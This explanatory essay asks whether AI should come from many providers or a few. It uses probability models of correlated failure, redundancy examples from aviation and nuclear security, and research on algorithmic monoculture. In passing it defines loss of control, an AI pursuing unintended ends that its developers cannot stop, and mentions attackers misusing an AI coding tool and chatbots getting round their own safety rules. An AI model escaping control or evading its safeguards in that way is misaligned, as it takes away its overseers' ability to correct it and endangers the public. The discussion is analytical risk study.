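# Many AI providers or a few: correlated failure, catastrophic risk and how widely AI deployment should be spread

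## What is being spread or concentrated

Hospitals, banks and government departments buy much of their AI from outside suppliers, and a large part of what they buy is built on a few very large models. Each buyer chooses, deliberately or by default, how many suppliers to depend on. It can use several, so that one supplier's fault does not affect everything it does, or it can use one or two and supervise them closely. Governments face a larger choice, because their rules and money affect how many companies build the most capable models. People who work on AI risk disagree about both choices. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people have different failures in mind and count different things when they talk about "many" or "few".

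A developer is an organisation that trains AI models, and a provider is one that sells or gives access to them. Often the two are the same company, but Microsoft, for example, sells access to models that OpenAI trained. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time.

Banner Health, a Phoenix-based group of 33 hospitals, gave its about 55,000 employees a private chatbot in late 2025. The chatbot runs on Anthropic's Claude models, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* (2026). HCA Healthcare and UCSF Health chose OpenAI, and Hackensack Meridian Health chose Google. Richard Zane, chief innovation officer of UCHealth in Colorado, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Anthropic is targeting health systems with Claude* that he expected Claude to be one model among several.

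Suppose a group about Banner's size wants to buy summaries of long patient charts, draft notes from clinic visits, and a chatbot for staff questions. It could buy all three from a single provider, or it could buy the summaries from Anthropic, the notes from Microsoft and the chatbot from OpenAI.

If a provider goes down for a morning, the group with one provider loses all three tools. The group with three providers loses only one tool, though it will probably have outages more often. Having three providers helps with wrong answers only if someone puts the same question to more than one of them and the answers differ. Several chatbots can give the same wrong answer. Arnett reports that when ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, asked several chatbots whether an electrode used in electrosurgery could go over a patient's shoulder blade, several said yes, although that placement can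 increase the risk of burns.

Using three companies raises the risk to patient data, however, since each now holds some of it. Matthew Anderson of the Arizona group HonorHealth says in TechTarget's *Balancing health AI management with growing vendor sprawl* that "every new vendor" creates another silo that can fail. A hospital is also open to attacks by hackers who use AI, whichever provider it pays and even if it uses no AI itself. Becker's Hospital Review reported findings by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to compromise at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina.

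Most hospital chief information officers would apparently prefer a single AI provider, mainly to save time. In Qventus' *72% of health system CIOs want a single comprehensive AI partner*, only 11% of those surveyed had one. Qventus sells AI to hospitals and would presumably like to be that partner, which is a reason for some caution about the 72%.

### Four different counts

"How many?" can be a question about any of these:

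- how many models check one decision, for instance whether a second model reads a chart summary against the chart before a doctor relies on it;
- how many providers one organisation uses;
- how many models a whole sector uses, such as all the hospitals in a country;
- how many developers train frontier models.

These counts can differ. The group with three providers still has only one model behind each decision, because each tool does its own job and none of them checks another. If every hospital group in the country copied its plan, each group would have three providers, but every chart summary in the country would come from Anthropic. If three groups instead each signed with a different provider for everything, each group would depend wholly on one company, while the sector would have a mix of providers.

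*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) applies the word "monoculture" to a whole sector. A domain is a monoculture when a single algorithm makes all its decisions of a certain type, and a polyculture when different algorithms make different decisions. The country of copied plans is therefore a monoculture for chart summaries, even if each hospital seems diversified. A wider sense of the word also covers models that have different names but make similar mistakes, since the different names do not protect patients from a shared mistake.

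A hospital controls how many models check its decisions and how many providers it signs with, but it has almost no say over what other hospitals buy. How many models and providers the whole sector uses depends on many hospitals' purchases, what regulators require, and what the big software vendors bundle. The sector can end up with fewer providers without any regulator or hospital association deciding that it should. For example, hospitals have lately been dropping separate AI vendors because Epic, which makes electronic health record software, now offers similar features inside its own product, according to HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026).

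A hospital that buys from three existing developers instead of one does not increase the number of frontier developers. The cost of entry limits that number. Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues, in *Generative AI Governance*, point to the expense of collecting training data and the need for immense computing power. Investors decide who can meet those costs, and governments can make entry easier or harder through subsidies, licensing or their own purchases.

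Government purchasing has changed an industry's structure before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Department of Defense required that at least two separate plants be able to make each critical military electronic component. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) proposes that governments follow this precedent for AI chips. It also recommends that several models inform each critical government decision, and that agencies buy from smaller AI companies as well as the largest. All three measures are described as diversity, but an agency could start consulting several models next month by itself, while broadening the supply of chips would take years and a lot of investment by others.

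### What lies underneath a product

Counting providers is difficult because products that seem separate can rely on the same technology one or two layers down. Staff see the application, such as a chatbot window or a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The application uses a model to produce the text. That model was built with particular training data and methods, and it runs in a company's data centres (the cloud), which run on chips.

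Stanford Medicine Children's Health in California and Boston Children's Hospital each built its own chatbot. As Arnett describes, both chatbots run on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and use OpenAI models, so the two applications depend on the same cloud provider and the same model developer.

The note-taking programs have more complicated supply chains. Microsoft sells one called Dragon Copilot. Epic sells a rival, but Microsoft supplies the technology that transcribes the conversation and identifies who is speaking, along with parts of the note itself, according to an Epic spokesperson in Digital Health News' *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool* (2025). A hospital that kept one program as a backup for the other would still depend on Microsoft for both. It is hard for customers to tell which AI models the programs use. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* on Dragon Copilot refers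 to content filters from the Azure OpenAI Service, which suggests OpenAI models, while Epic mentions only "a variety of different models" on Azure in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*.

An organization that deliberately gets its AI tools from several sources can still find the same supplier behind more than one of them. Mount Sinai in New York aims to build a third of its new AI tools in house, get a third through Epic and buy a third from other vendors, according to HealthLeaders. At least two of these sources involve Microsoft, since Mount Sinai's own developers use Microsoft tools and Epic's note-taking program uses models through Microsoft's cloud.

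Models from rival developers also share components. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists three: the transformer, a design for processing text that nearly all current language models use; training data such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; and tuning methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model. Krishnan and colleagues warn that, because training data overlap, the risk of shared errors could be far larger than market shares suggest. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the more general component sharing hypothesis, which holds that when different organisations use the same underlying model, or models with the same training data, the same people are more likely to lose out everywhere. Shared components make shared errors more likely, but how much more likely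 needs to be measured.

Rivals can share buildings too. Anthropic rents all the computing capacity of one data centre from SpaceX, whose own AI model, Grok, competes with Claude. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* recounts that Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all had trouble on the morning of 3 September 2026, and that SpaceX traced Grok's trouble to a data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic had not said whether its own failure was connected, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), and OpenAI blamed a routing error, so a common cause is unproven. Either way, the rental means that Claude and Grok both depend on SpaceX's infrastructure. Most of the chips that AI providers use also come from one company, Nvidia, and prue argues that a flaw in the chips' built-in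 software, or a break in supply, could degrade several providers' systems at once.

The layer at which a hospital should count its suppliers depends on where the fault would begin. A bug in Epic's note screen affects only Epic's customers, whichever model the screen uses. A false medical belief common on the web could appear in all three providers' products. A fire in a data centre stops everything that runs there, including models that have nothing else in common.

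### Failures that society can repair and failures it cannot

A mundane failure is an error, outage or other harm that society can notice, survive and repair. It may still be enormous. Bad dosing advice that killed thousands of patients before anyone found the cause would count as mundane. An existential failure is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which nobody could repair afterwards.

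The definition refers to repair by society. A patient whose tumour went unmentioned may get no second chance, but the hospital can change its practice, and so can every other hospital that hears of the case. Someone first has to notice the error. Felix Busch, a physician at the Technical University of Munich, told Arnett that he worries more about omissions than inventions, because a summary that leaves out a lung nodule still reads well. Hospitals also need a way to pass the news on. Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. Trial and error works for failures of this kind but cannot work for an existential failure, which leaves no chance to try again.

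Ordinary errors and outages belong almost entirely at the mundane end, though exceptions are conceivable. prue imagines several governments whose AI systems, trained on much the same diplomatic texts, all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war and advise a forceful response. The essay calls the scenario "somewhat absurd", but it shows how an error could grow if enough decision-makers shared it and nobody questioned it.

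Misuse, meaning people using an AI system to cause serious harm, covers much more of the scale. The break-ins in Argentina were serious, but the hospitals could recover from them. At the far end, people fear a weapon, such as an engineered disease, that a small group could release and nobody could contain.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. Some published definitions are much broader than others. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum", and on a loose reading it includes a chatbot that gets round one of its own safety rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively hand over control, with no clear path to regaining it. This gradual handover need not involve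 a system with unintended ends, so it falls outside the definition given first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets a higher bar, requiring that one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds on this distinction between costly and impossible recovery, and the two cases fall in different places on the scale. If people can regain control, at whatever cost, the failure was mundane. If they cannot, it may well be existential even if everyone survives, because a much worse future would then be permanent.

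The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that loss of control would require a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely that is. The report, published in February 2026, assessed that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. The Singapore document, from later that year, describes evidence about component capabilities but still no demonstration that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

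### The case for many and the case for few

People who favour many providers and developers usually start with the risk of shared flaws. If every hospital and ministry relies on one model, they all have its blind spots at the same time, with no second opinion to expose them. "Safety is error correction," writes Konwinski (2026) in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, which credits progress in medicine and aviation to the many people who could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that restricting who may have powerful AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. *Given one AI, why not more?* proposes that people would have no chance against a single AI that was powerful enough to end humanity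 and set out to do so, but that other AIs of similar power might take their side. Another concern is who would own the single AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It finds the question very unclear and leans tentatively against a merger, because it would concentrate power.

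The case for few providers starts with the risk that one sufficiently capable model could do irreparable harm, which the good behaviour of all the others may not undo. Every further developer with its own methods is another chance for such a model to appear. *We're quite lucky that labs are building AI* argues that extinction is more likely if four laboratories do four different things than if they all do the same thing, because any one of the four being dangerous enough would cause it. Similarity also helps safety researchers, who then have one kind of system to study instead of a dozen. Competing projects have a reason to hurry to develop new capabilities before their rivals do, a pressure that Forethought expects centralisation to change. Supervision also takes up skilled people's time. In a survey described by TechTarget, 4% of hospital technology leaders said they had the IT staff and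 resources to keep up the oversight their AI vendors already demand. Those who argue for few would rather have a handful of frontier models under constant inspection and strong security than a larger number that nobody has time to examine properly.

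## When every model must fail and when one is enough

The case for many AI providers and the case for few rest on different assumptions about how failures combine. If a hospital keeps a second chatbot as a backup, its staff go without only when both are down. This is an all-must-fail loss, which occurs only if every available system fails. If two companies each own a model that could end humanity, only one of the models has to go wrong for that to happen. This is a one-is-enough loss, which occurs if any single system fails.

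A few short calculations show how much an extra system helps when every model must fail for a catastrophe to happen, and how much it hurts when one failure is enough. The probabilities are illustrative, because nobody knows how likely a particular frontier model is to cause a catastrophe, but the calculations show which quantities matter and whether each raises or lowers the risk.

### Four independent systems

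Suppose each of four systems has a 1% chance of failing over some period, such as a morning for an outage or a decade for a catastrophe. Suppose also that the failures are independent, meaning that one system's failure doesn't change the others' chances of failing. The chance that all four fail is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100 million.

Each system works with probability 99%, so all four work with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 96.1%. At least one fails in the remaining 3.9% of cases.

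For n systems that each fail with probability p, the formulas are:

- all of them fail: pⁿ
- at least one fails: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Adding systems makes it less likely that all fail and more likely that at least one does. If 100 systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63%.

Engineers have relied on the all-fail formula for decades, partly because it gives them figures that no laboratory test could. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that if a part fails with probability one in 10,000, two independent copies both fail with probability one in 100 million. This multiplication is wrong if the failures aren't independent. In June 1982 a British Airways 747, a plane that can fly fairly safely on one engine, lost all four over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The engines restarted after the plane descended out of the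 cloud. Downer reports that the industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

### A cause that all the systems share

The ash was a common cause, meaning one flaw, event or dependency that makes several systems fail together. Failures are correlated when they happen together more often than they would if they were independent.

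Nuclear engineers allow for this with a simple method called the beta-factor model. It assumes that every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software. The model needs one extra number, c, which is the share of each system's failures due to the common cause.

If each of the four systems still fails 1% of the time but c is 0.5, half of each system's failures come from the common cause and half from its own faults. The common cause occurs with probability 0.5% and makes all four fail. The chance that all four fail separately is so small that it hardly affects the total. The probability that all four fail is therefore about 0.5%, or 500,000 times what it was when the systems were independent.

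For nothing to fail, the common cause must not occur and each of the four systems must also avoid its own faults. Each of these five conditions holds with probability 99.5%, so all five hold with probability 0.995⁵, or 97.5%. The chance of at least one failure falls from 3.9% to 2.5% because more of the failures now happen together.

| Share of failures from the common cause | All four fail | At least one fails |
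|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the four systems are one system under four names. The Ariane 5 rocket had the same weakness on its first flight in 1996. When a number was too large for its guidance computer to handle, the computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup. Downer writes that the backup shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason.

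Correlation changes the all-fail column far more than the other column. When the common cause accounts for only a tenth of failures, the chance that every model fails is 100,000 times as high as under independence, while the chance of at least one failure barely changes. Adding providers also cannot reduce the all-fail probability below c × p, the chance of the common cause itself. A hospital whose four providers share a flaw therefore gains almost nothing by adding a fifth that shares it, and would do better to find a provider without the flaw.

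When one failure is enough to cause a loss, correlation between systems makes that loss less likely. The earlier argument that four laboratories are safer doing the same thing than four different things relies on this effect. But the calculation assumes that each system's probability of failure stays at 1%. If all four laboratories adopted a more dangerous method, their failures would coincide more often but also happen more often, and the public could easily end up worse off.

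Engineers try to reduce c through design diversity, in which separate teams design different devices for the same job. Downer reports experiments in which this made systems safer than identical copies would be, but less safe than they would be if failures were fully independent. The teams often have similar training and similar ideas about what conditions are normal, and a 20-pound swan will strain any engine built for 4-pound birds. A stronger form, functional diversity, uses different inputs. For instance, US Navy navigators check satellite positions against landmarks. By analogy, a hospital that wants to catch wrong doses in chart summaries may learn more from comparing the summaries with the pharmacy's records than from asking another language model that read the same chart. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*,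 conclude that redundant components rarely fail independently, but that adding a redundant component generally makes the system less likely to fail.

### Why comparing systems in pairs is not enough

The beta-factor model is crude, since a real common cause might hit three systems and spare the fourth. But measuring how often each pair of systems fails together is not enough to replace it, because those pairwise rates don't determine how often all the systems fail together, as a test of four questions shows.

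Suppose three models answer the same four questions. Model A gets questions 1 and 2 wrong, B gets 1 and 3 wrong, and C gets 1 and 4 wrong. Each model is wrong half the time, each pair is wrong together on one question in four, and all three are wrong on question 1. If C instead gets 2 and 3 wrong, the rates for each model and each pair stay the same, but no question is missed by all three. Someone who knew only how often each pair fails together could not tell the two cases apart.

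Chen (2026) proves the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and adds that it limits every method of choosing among models' answers. A vote, for example, cannot produce the right answer if no model gave it. In Chen's largest test, all 67 models failed the same mathematics problems more than twice as often as the figures for pairs of models predicted, though this result rests on only 17 problems.

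### Losses that need some failures but not all

Many losses fall between the two extremes. In 1956, John von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several unreliable machines and accepting the answer that most of them give. With five machines, the result is wrong only if at least three are wrong. This kind of loss requires at least k failures out of n, and in this example k is 3 and n is 5. When one failure is enough, k is 1, and when every model must fail, k equals n.

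Suppose five independent systems each fail 10% of the time. The chance of a loss is:

- 41% if one failure is enough;
- 8.1% if it takes two;
- 0.9% if it takes three, a majority;
- 0.001% if it takes all five.

A single system would fail 10% of the time. Five systems are about four times as dangerous as one when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe (k = 1), and about twelve times as safe when three must fail (k = 3). Even if we know exactly how reliable each system is, we can't say whether five are better than one without knowing k.

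With k = 2, whether using several systems helps also depends on p. If each system failed 20% of the time instead of 10%, the chance of two or more failures among five would be 26%, compared with 20% for relying on one system. Majority voting on yes-or-no questions also does worse than a single voter when each voter is wrong more than half the time. Common causes of failure make majority voting less effective too. If half of each system's 10% failure rate came from a common cause, a majority of the five would fail about 5% of the time. That is still better than a single system, but much worse than the 0.9% expected if the systems failed independently.

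The people who design a process often decide how many models must fail before the process does. Suppose a hospital has two models check each chart summary for missing findings. Each model overlooks 10% of omissions and objects to 5% of sound summaries, and their mistakes are independent. If staff hold back and recheck a summary whenever either model objects, only 1% of omissions get through, but staff must recheck almost 10% of the sound summaries. If they wait until both models object, they recheck only 0.25% of the sound summaries but let through 19% of the omissions. Under either rule, one kind of mistake happens only when both models err, while the other happens when at least one does.

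### Two models in sequence

Buying from two providers can make a single task less reliable. Suppose a hospital uses one provider's model to transcribe a consultation and another provider's model to turn the transcript into a note. If each does its job 99% of the time, and the note-writing model cannot repair a bad transcript, both steps succeed about 0.99 × 0.99 = 98% of the time. The task then fails about 2% of the time, twice as often as either model. A sequence of ten such steps would fail almost 10% of the time.

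The hospital could instead have each provider take over the other's step when the other fails. A step would then fail only if both providers failed at it. If their failures are independent, that would happen 0.01% of the time, and the whole task would fail about 0.02% of the time.

This works only if someone or something notices the failure and switches. A wrong dose in a fluent note is harder to notice than an outage. The switching mechanism can also fail. If it fails 0.1% of the time, the task's failure rate rises from 0.02% to about 0.12%. A backup switch would require something to choose between the two, and Downer points out that this leads to an infinite regress. Pilots also make mistakes when they have to do the switching. In January 1989, one of the two engines of a British Midland 737 failed near Kegworth in England, the pilot shut down the working one, and the plane crashed.

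### Sharing users among providers

Dividing users among several equally reliable providers, so that each user depends on only one, does not reduce the average amount of harm.

If a country's 400 hospitals all use one AI provider with a 1% chance of failing, the expected number of hospitals affected is 4. If four such providers serve 100 hospitals each, each provider adds 1 to the expected number, so the total is still 4. This holds even if the providers' failures share a common cause, because each hospital still has a 1% chance of being affected.

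Adding providers changes how the harm is spread. With one provider, there is a 1% chance that all 400 hospitals are in trouble at once, while with four independent providers there is a 3.9% chance that some are, nearly always exactly 100.

Using several providers instead of one can reduce expected damage if damage grows faster than the number of hospitals affected. When 100 of 400 hospitals lose a system they depend on, the other 300 can take their urgent patients, but when all 400 lose it, there is nowhere to send anyone. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number affected, so that if an outage at 100 hospitals counts as 1, an outage at all 400 counts as 16. If each provider has a 1% chance of failing, the expected damage is 0.16 with one provider and about 0.04 with four independent ones serving 100 hospitals each. If half of the four providers' failures came from a common cause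 that took down all four, it would be about 0.10.

Damage can also grow more slowly than the number of users affected. If a model gives a terrorist group working instructions for starting an epidemic, the harm is much the same whether the provider has a tenth of the market or all of it. Splitting the users among four such providers leaves the average number exposed to a faulty provider unchanged but makes the epidemic almost four times as likely. One-is-enough losses are the extreme case, in which the first failure does all the damage.

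Irreversibility is another reason to care about the spread. The average loss is the same whether all 400 hospitals lose their systems at once or 100 lose them on each of four separate occasions. But society can recover between the smaller losses, and the hospitals that still work can show the others what to do. If every hospital had given up its older procedures for the same tool and that tool failed permanently, nobody would be left to teach those procedures. This is a reason to spread users out only if the smaller failures are recoverable.

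### Replacing several developers with one

Now suppose a government could replace n developers, each with probability p of causing a catastrophe, by a single developer with probability q. If one failure is enough, the change makes the world safer when

q < 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If four independent developers each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 3.9%. A single developer replacing them could be almost four times as likely to fail as any one of them, and the world would still be slightly safer. Four developers are as safe as one developer at 1% only if each reduces its risk to about 0.25%.

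If half of the four developers' risk comes from a common cause, the single developer's risk must be lower still, below 2.5%, for a merger to reduce the overall risk. People who believe that all the laboratories are likely to make the same fatal mistake should therefore expect less benefit from a merger than people who think each laboratory would fail in its own way.

When a loss occurs only if every model fails, a single provider with failure probability q is safer than n independent providers, each with failure probability p, only if q < pⁿ. If each of four independent providers fails 1% of the time, a single provider would have to fail less than once in 100 million occasions, which is unattainable. If half the failures have a common cause, the single provider would need a failure rate below only about 0.5%, making it twice as reliable as each of the four. Close supervision might conceivably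 achieve that. The claim that several providers make a good backup therefore depends heavily on evidence that their models fail independently.

Real developers are unlikely to be equally careful. Suppose three developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fourth has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 5.3%. Closing the careless developer would reduce that to 0.3%, while closing a careful one would barely lower it, and merging all four under the careless one's methods would leave it at about 5%. When risks are this unequal, the number of developers matters much less than which ones remain. Backups are different, because adding even a provider that fails half the time halves the chance that all providers are down at once, as long as its failures are independent of the others'.

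The condition also treats p and q as fixed, but each developer's risk probably depends on how many rivals it has. If competition makes everyone less careful, going from four developers to one lowers the risk for a reason the formula leaves out. If a developer without rivals becomes complacent, q could be higher than expected.

### When safety depends on effort

Economists have studied how the number of participants affects the care each takes. A public good benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, and economists usually assume that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules. For a weakest-link good, the amount available is the smallest contribution anyone makes, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. For a best-shot good, it is the largest, as when there is one prize and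 anyone's effort might win it for the whole community.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. Attackers will come over a single wall at its lowest point, but if the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest matters. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model is a weakest-link good if the thieves would accept any developer's model, because they can target the company that guards its model worst. Finding a way to detect deception in AI models is closer to a best-shot good, since one success may be enough if the discoverer shares it.

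Hirshleifer showed that people's tendency to contribute too little to public goods is milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. A best-shot good depends only on the largest effort, so everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to make it. With a weakest-link good, the smallest effort determines the result, so nobody can leave the work to others without making everyone worse off, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory with volunteers and found strong support for it.

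Varian's analysis is less encouraging for security. In a weakest-link system, effort settles at the level chosen by whoever gains least from safety relative to its cost, and nobody has a reason to do more. If participants' costs differ, a larger group is likely to include someone with a higher cost, so the system becomes less reliable as the group grows. If participants are identical, adding more makes no difference in Varian's model.

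That last result is consistent with 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with n even when the developers are identical. Varian's model describes how hard developers try, while the formula gives the chance that at least one is unlucky despite trying. More developers can therefore increase a one-is-enough risk both by making it more likely that one of them is careless and by creating more chances for bad luck.

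Varian also finds that the legal remedy differs for weakest-link systems. Making one party pay for every failure, whether or not it was careless, does not generally work for them, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to do its own share. A court does better to set a standard of care and hold anyone who falls below it liable. This would support a minimum security standard for every AI developer, including small ones.

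### Engines, guards and insiders

So far each extra system has been either a backup or a hazard, but an extra aircraft engine is both. It can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy the plane. Downer imagines a very unreliable engine that fails on one flight in ten and explodes in one out of every ten failures. The plane crashes if any engine explodes or if all of them fail. It would therefore crash on 10% of flights with one engine, 2.8% with two, 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four. The second engine makes a crash much less likely, but each one after that raises the risk of an explosion by more than it lowers the risk that all the engines fail.

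Boeing used much more realistic figures for its 777, reached a similar conclusion and gave the plane two engines. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints a passage in which the political scientist Scott Sagan also uses the example, but assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If Downer's engines behaved like that, two would still be the best number, but a plane with three would crash more often than a plane with one. An extra AI developer would resemble an extra engine if its models could help to contain a rival's dangerous one. Whether they could is disputed.

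Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied this reasoning to nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. Each new guard might stop an attack, but might also be working for the attackers, and one such insider could defeat the rest. Unlike engines, guards also know about each other, so each may be less alert because they believe somebody else is watching. And managers who feel safer may take more risks. Sagan blames this last effect for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers worried that cold weather might impair a rubber seal, but they agreed to launch after an official reminded them of the second seal behind it, and the cold impaired both seals.

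Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects were possible but objected that Sagan had assumed their size. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If a site is safe whenever at least one guard succeeds, protection is best with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn changed only one assumption, making each new guard cut the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Protection then rose well above Sagan's peak and never collapsed. With a 5% cut, it rose to nearly 100% and stayed there for as many guards as Bunn considered. Bunn thought the milder assumptions more plausible because many well-run sites employ large numbers of guards. He suggested testing the assumptions with the mock attacks that American nuclear plants already staged.

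Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three effects. In the simulation, insiders made security fall as the guard force grew, and inattention made this worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site more exposed to insiders. The result about insiders assumes that the capacity to vet and supervise guards stays fixed while their number rises. That is a reasonable worry about AI developers too, if a regulator has only enough skilled inspectors for three companies and has to cover twelve, but it is also a reason to hire more inspectors.

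Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can make insiders less dangerous. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty probably would not be. A site with enough staff can also require two people to be present wherever one person could cause a catastrophe. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an insider, the chance that both guards in a pair are insiders is 0.01%, provided that nobody recruited the two together.

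## Many organisations relying on the same model's judgement

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop, often a single strain, over a large area. A disease that can kill one plant can then kill them all. Security researchers borrowed the word for software. In 2003 Dan Geer and six colleagues warned that so many computers ran Microsoft's software that one flaw could expose most of them at once. Krishnan and colleagues add that the huge market share of Windows gave attackers a reason to look for such flaws.

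When many organisations rely on the same AI model's judgement, the model can give all of them the same wrong answer. This is harder to notice than a crop failure or a computer crash because the model keeps running. If a model underrates self-employed borrowers, for example, each bank that uses it sees only an ordinary list of rejections. A borrower who is turned down and applies to another of these banks is assessed with the same error.

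### Why two firms might both choose the same algorithm and lose by it

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm without any shock, even if the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces. The farming comparison misses this because it suggests that a monoculture does well until a shock hits it.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two firms' evaluators make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available, and candidates always accept.

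A small example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Two firms are hiring from a pool in which one candidate is a star and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's own evaluators rank the star first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Otherwise, the star ranks too low for either firm to hire.

If both firms use their own evaluators, and each set of evaluators misses the star 40% of the time, both miss the star 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so one of the firms hires the star 84% of the time. If both use the algorithm, one of them hires the star only 80% of the time, because when the algorithm ranks the star too low, the firm that hires second uses the same ranking and misses the star too.

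The firms will nevertheless both choose the algorithm. These are one firm's chances of getting the star:

| This firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluators | 42% | 36% |
| The algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The 56%, for instance, is the average of two equally likely cases. If the firm hires first, it gets the star with probability 80%. If it hires second, it gets the star only if the rival's evaluators missed the star (40%) and the algorithm didn't (80%), which has a probability of 32%.

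Each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both adopt it, and each ends up with a 40% chance instead of 42%. If only one firm went back to its own evaluators, its chance would fall to 36%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver has a reason to take it.

The problem in this example is that the firms share an algorithm. If they used two different algorithms, each 80% accurate and with independent errors, at least one firm would hire the star 96% of the time. A second vendor would help a lot here, provided its errors were independent.

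The harm also depends on the algorithm being only somewhat better than the evaluators. If the evaluators are right 60% of the time, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only when its accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Below 75%, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better by keeping its own evaluators. Above 84%, the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion. So it can be worth having many organisations use the same model if it is far better than the people it replaces, even though they will all make the same mistakes.

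Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a more general result. However accurate the evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt although they would hire better people without it. The proof needs two conditions:

- when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list;
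- the firm that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

Whether these hold depends on what kind of errors the rankings contain. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, but in another, the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. With three candidates and one common kind of error, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases in which a gain turns into a loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that monoculture does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare in the hiring market it studies, but leaves open whether this holds in other models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*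 (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms use the algorithm's output as one input to a strategy instead of just following it. For example, a firm might approach good candidates whom its rivals will probably pass over.

### People whom every system fails

A 4% loss in the average quality of hires could hide a much larger loss to a few people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "outcome homogenisation" for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. Someone who gets only bad outcomes suffers a "systemic failure", in the paper's terms. This is an all-must-fail loss, because one job offer or one loan would have been enough for that person.

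One measure of homogenisation is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. If three banks each wrongly reject 10% of good borrowers, and their errors are independent, all three will reject 0.1% of good borrowers. The ratio is 20 if the real figure is 2%, and 100 if the banks all reject the same people.

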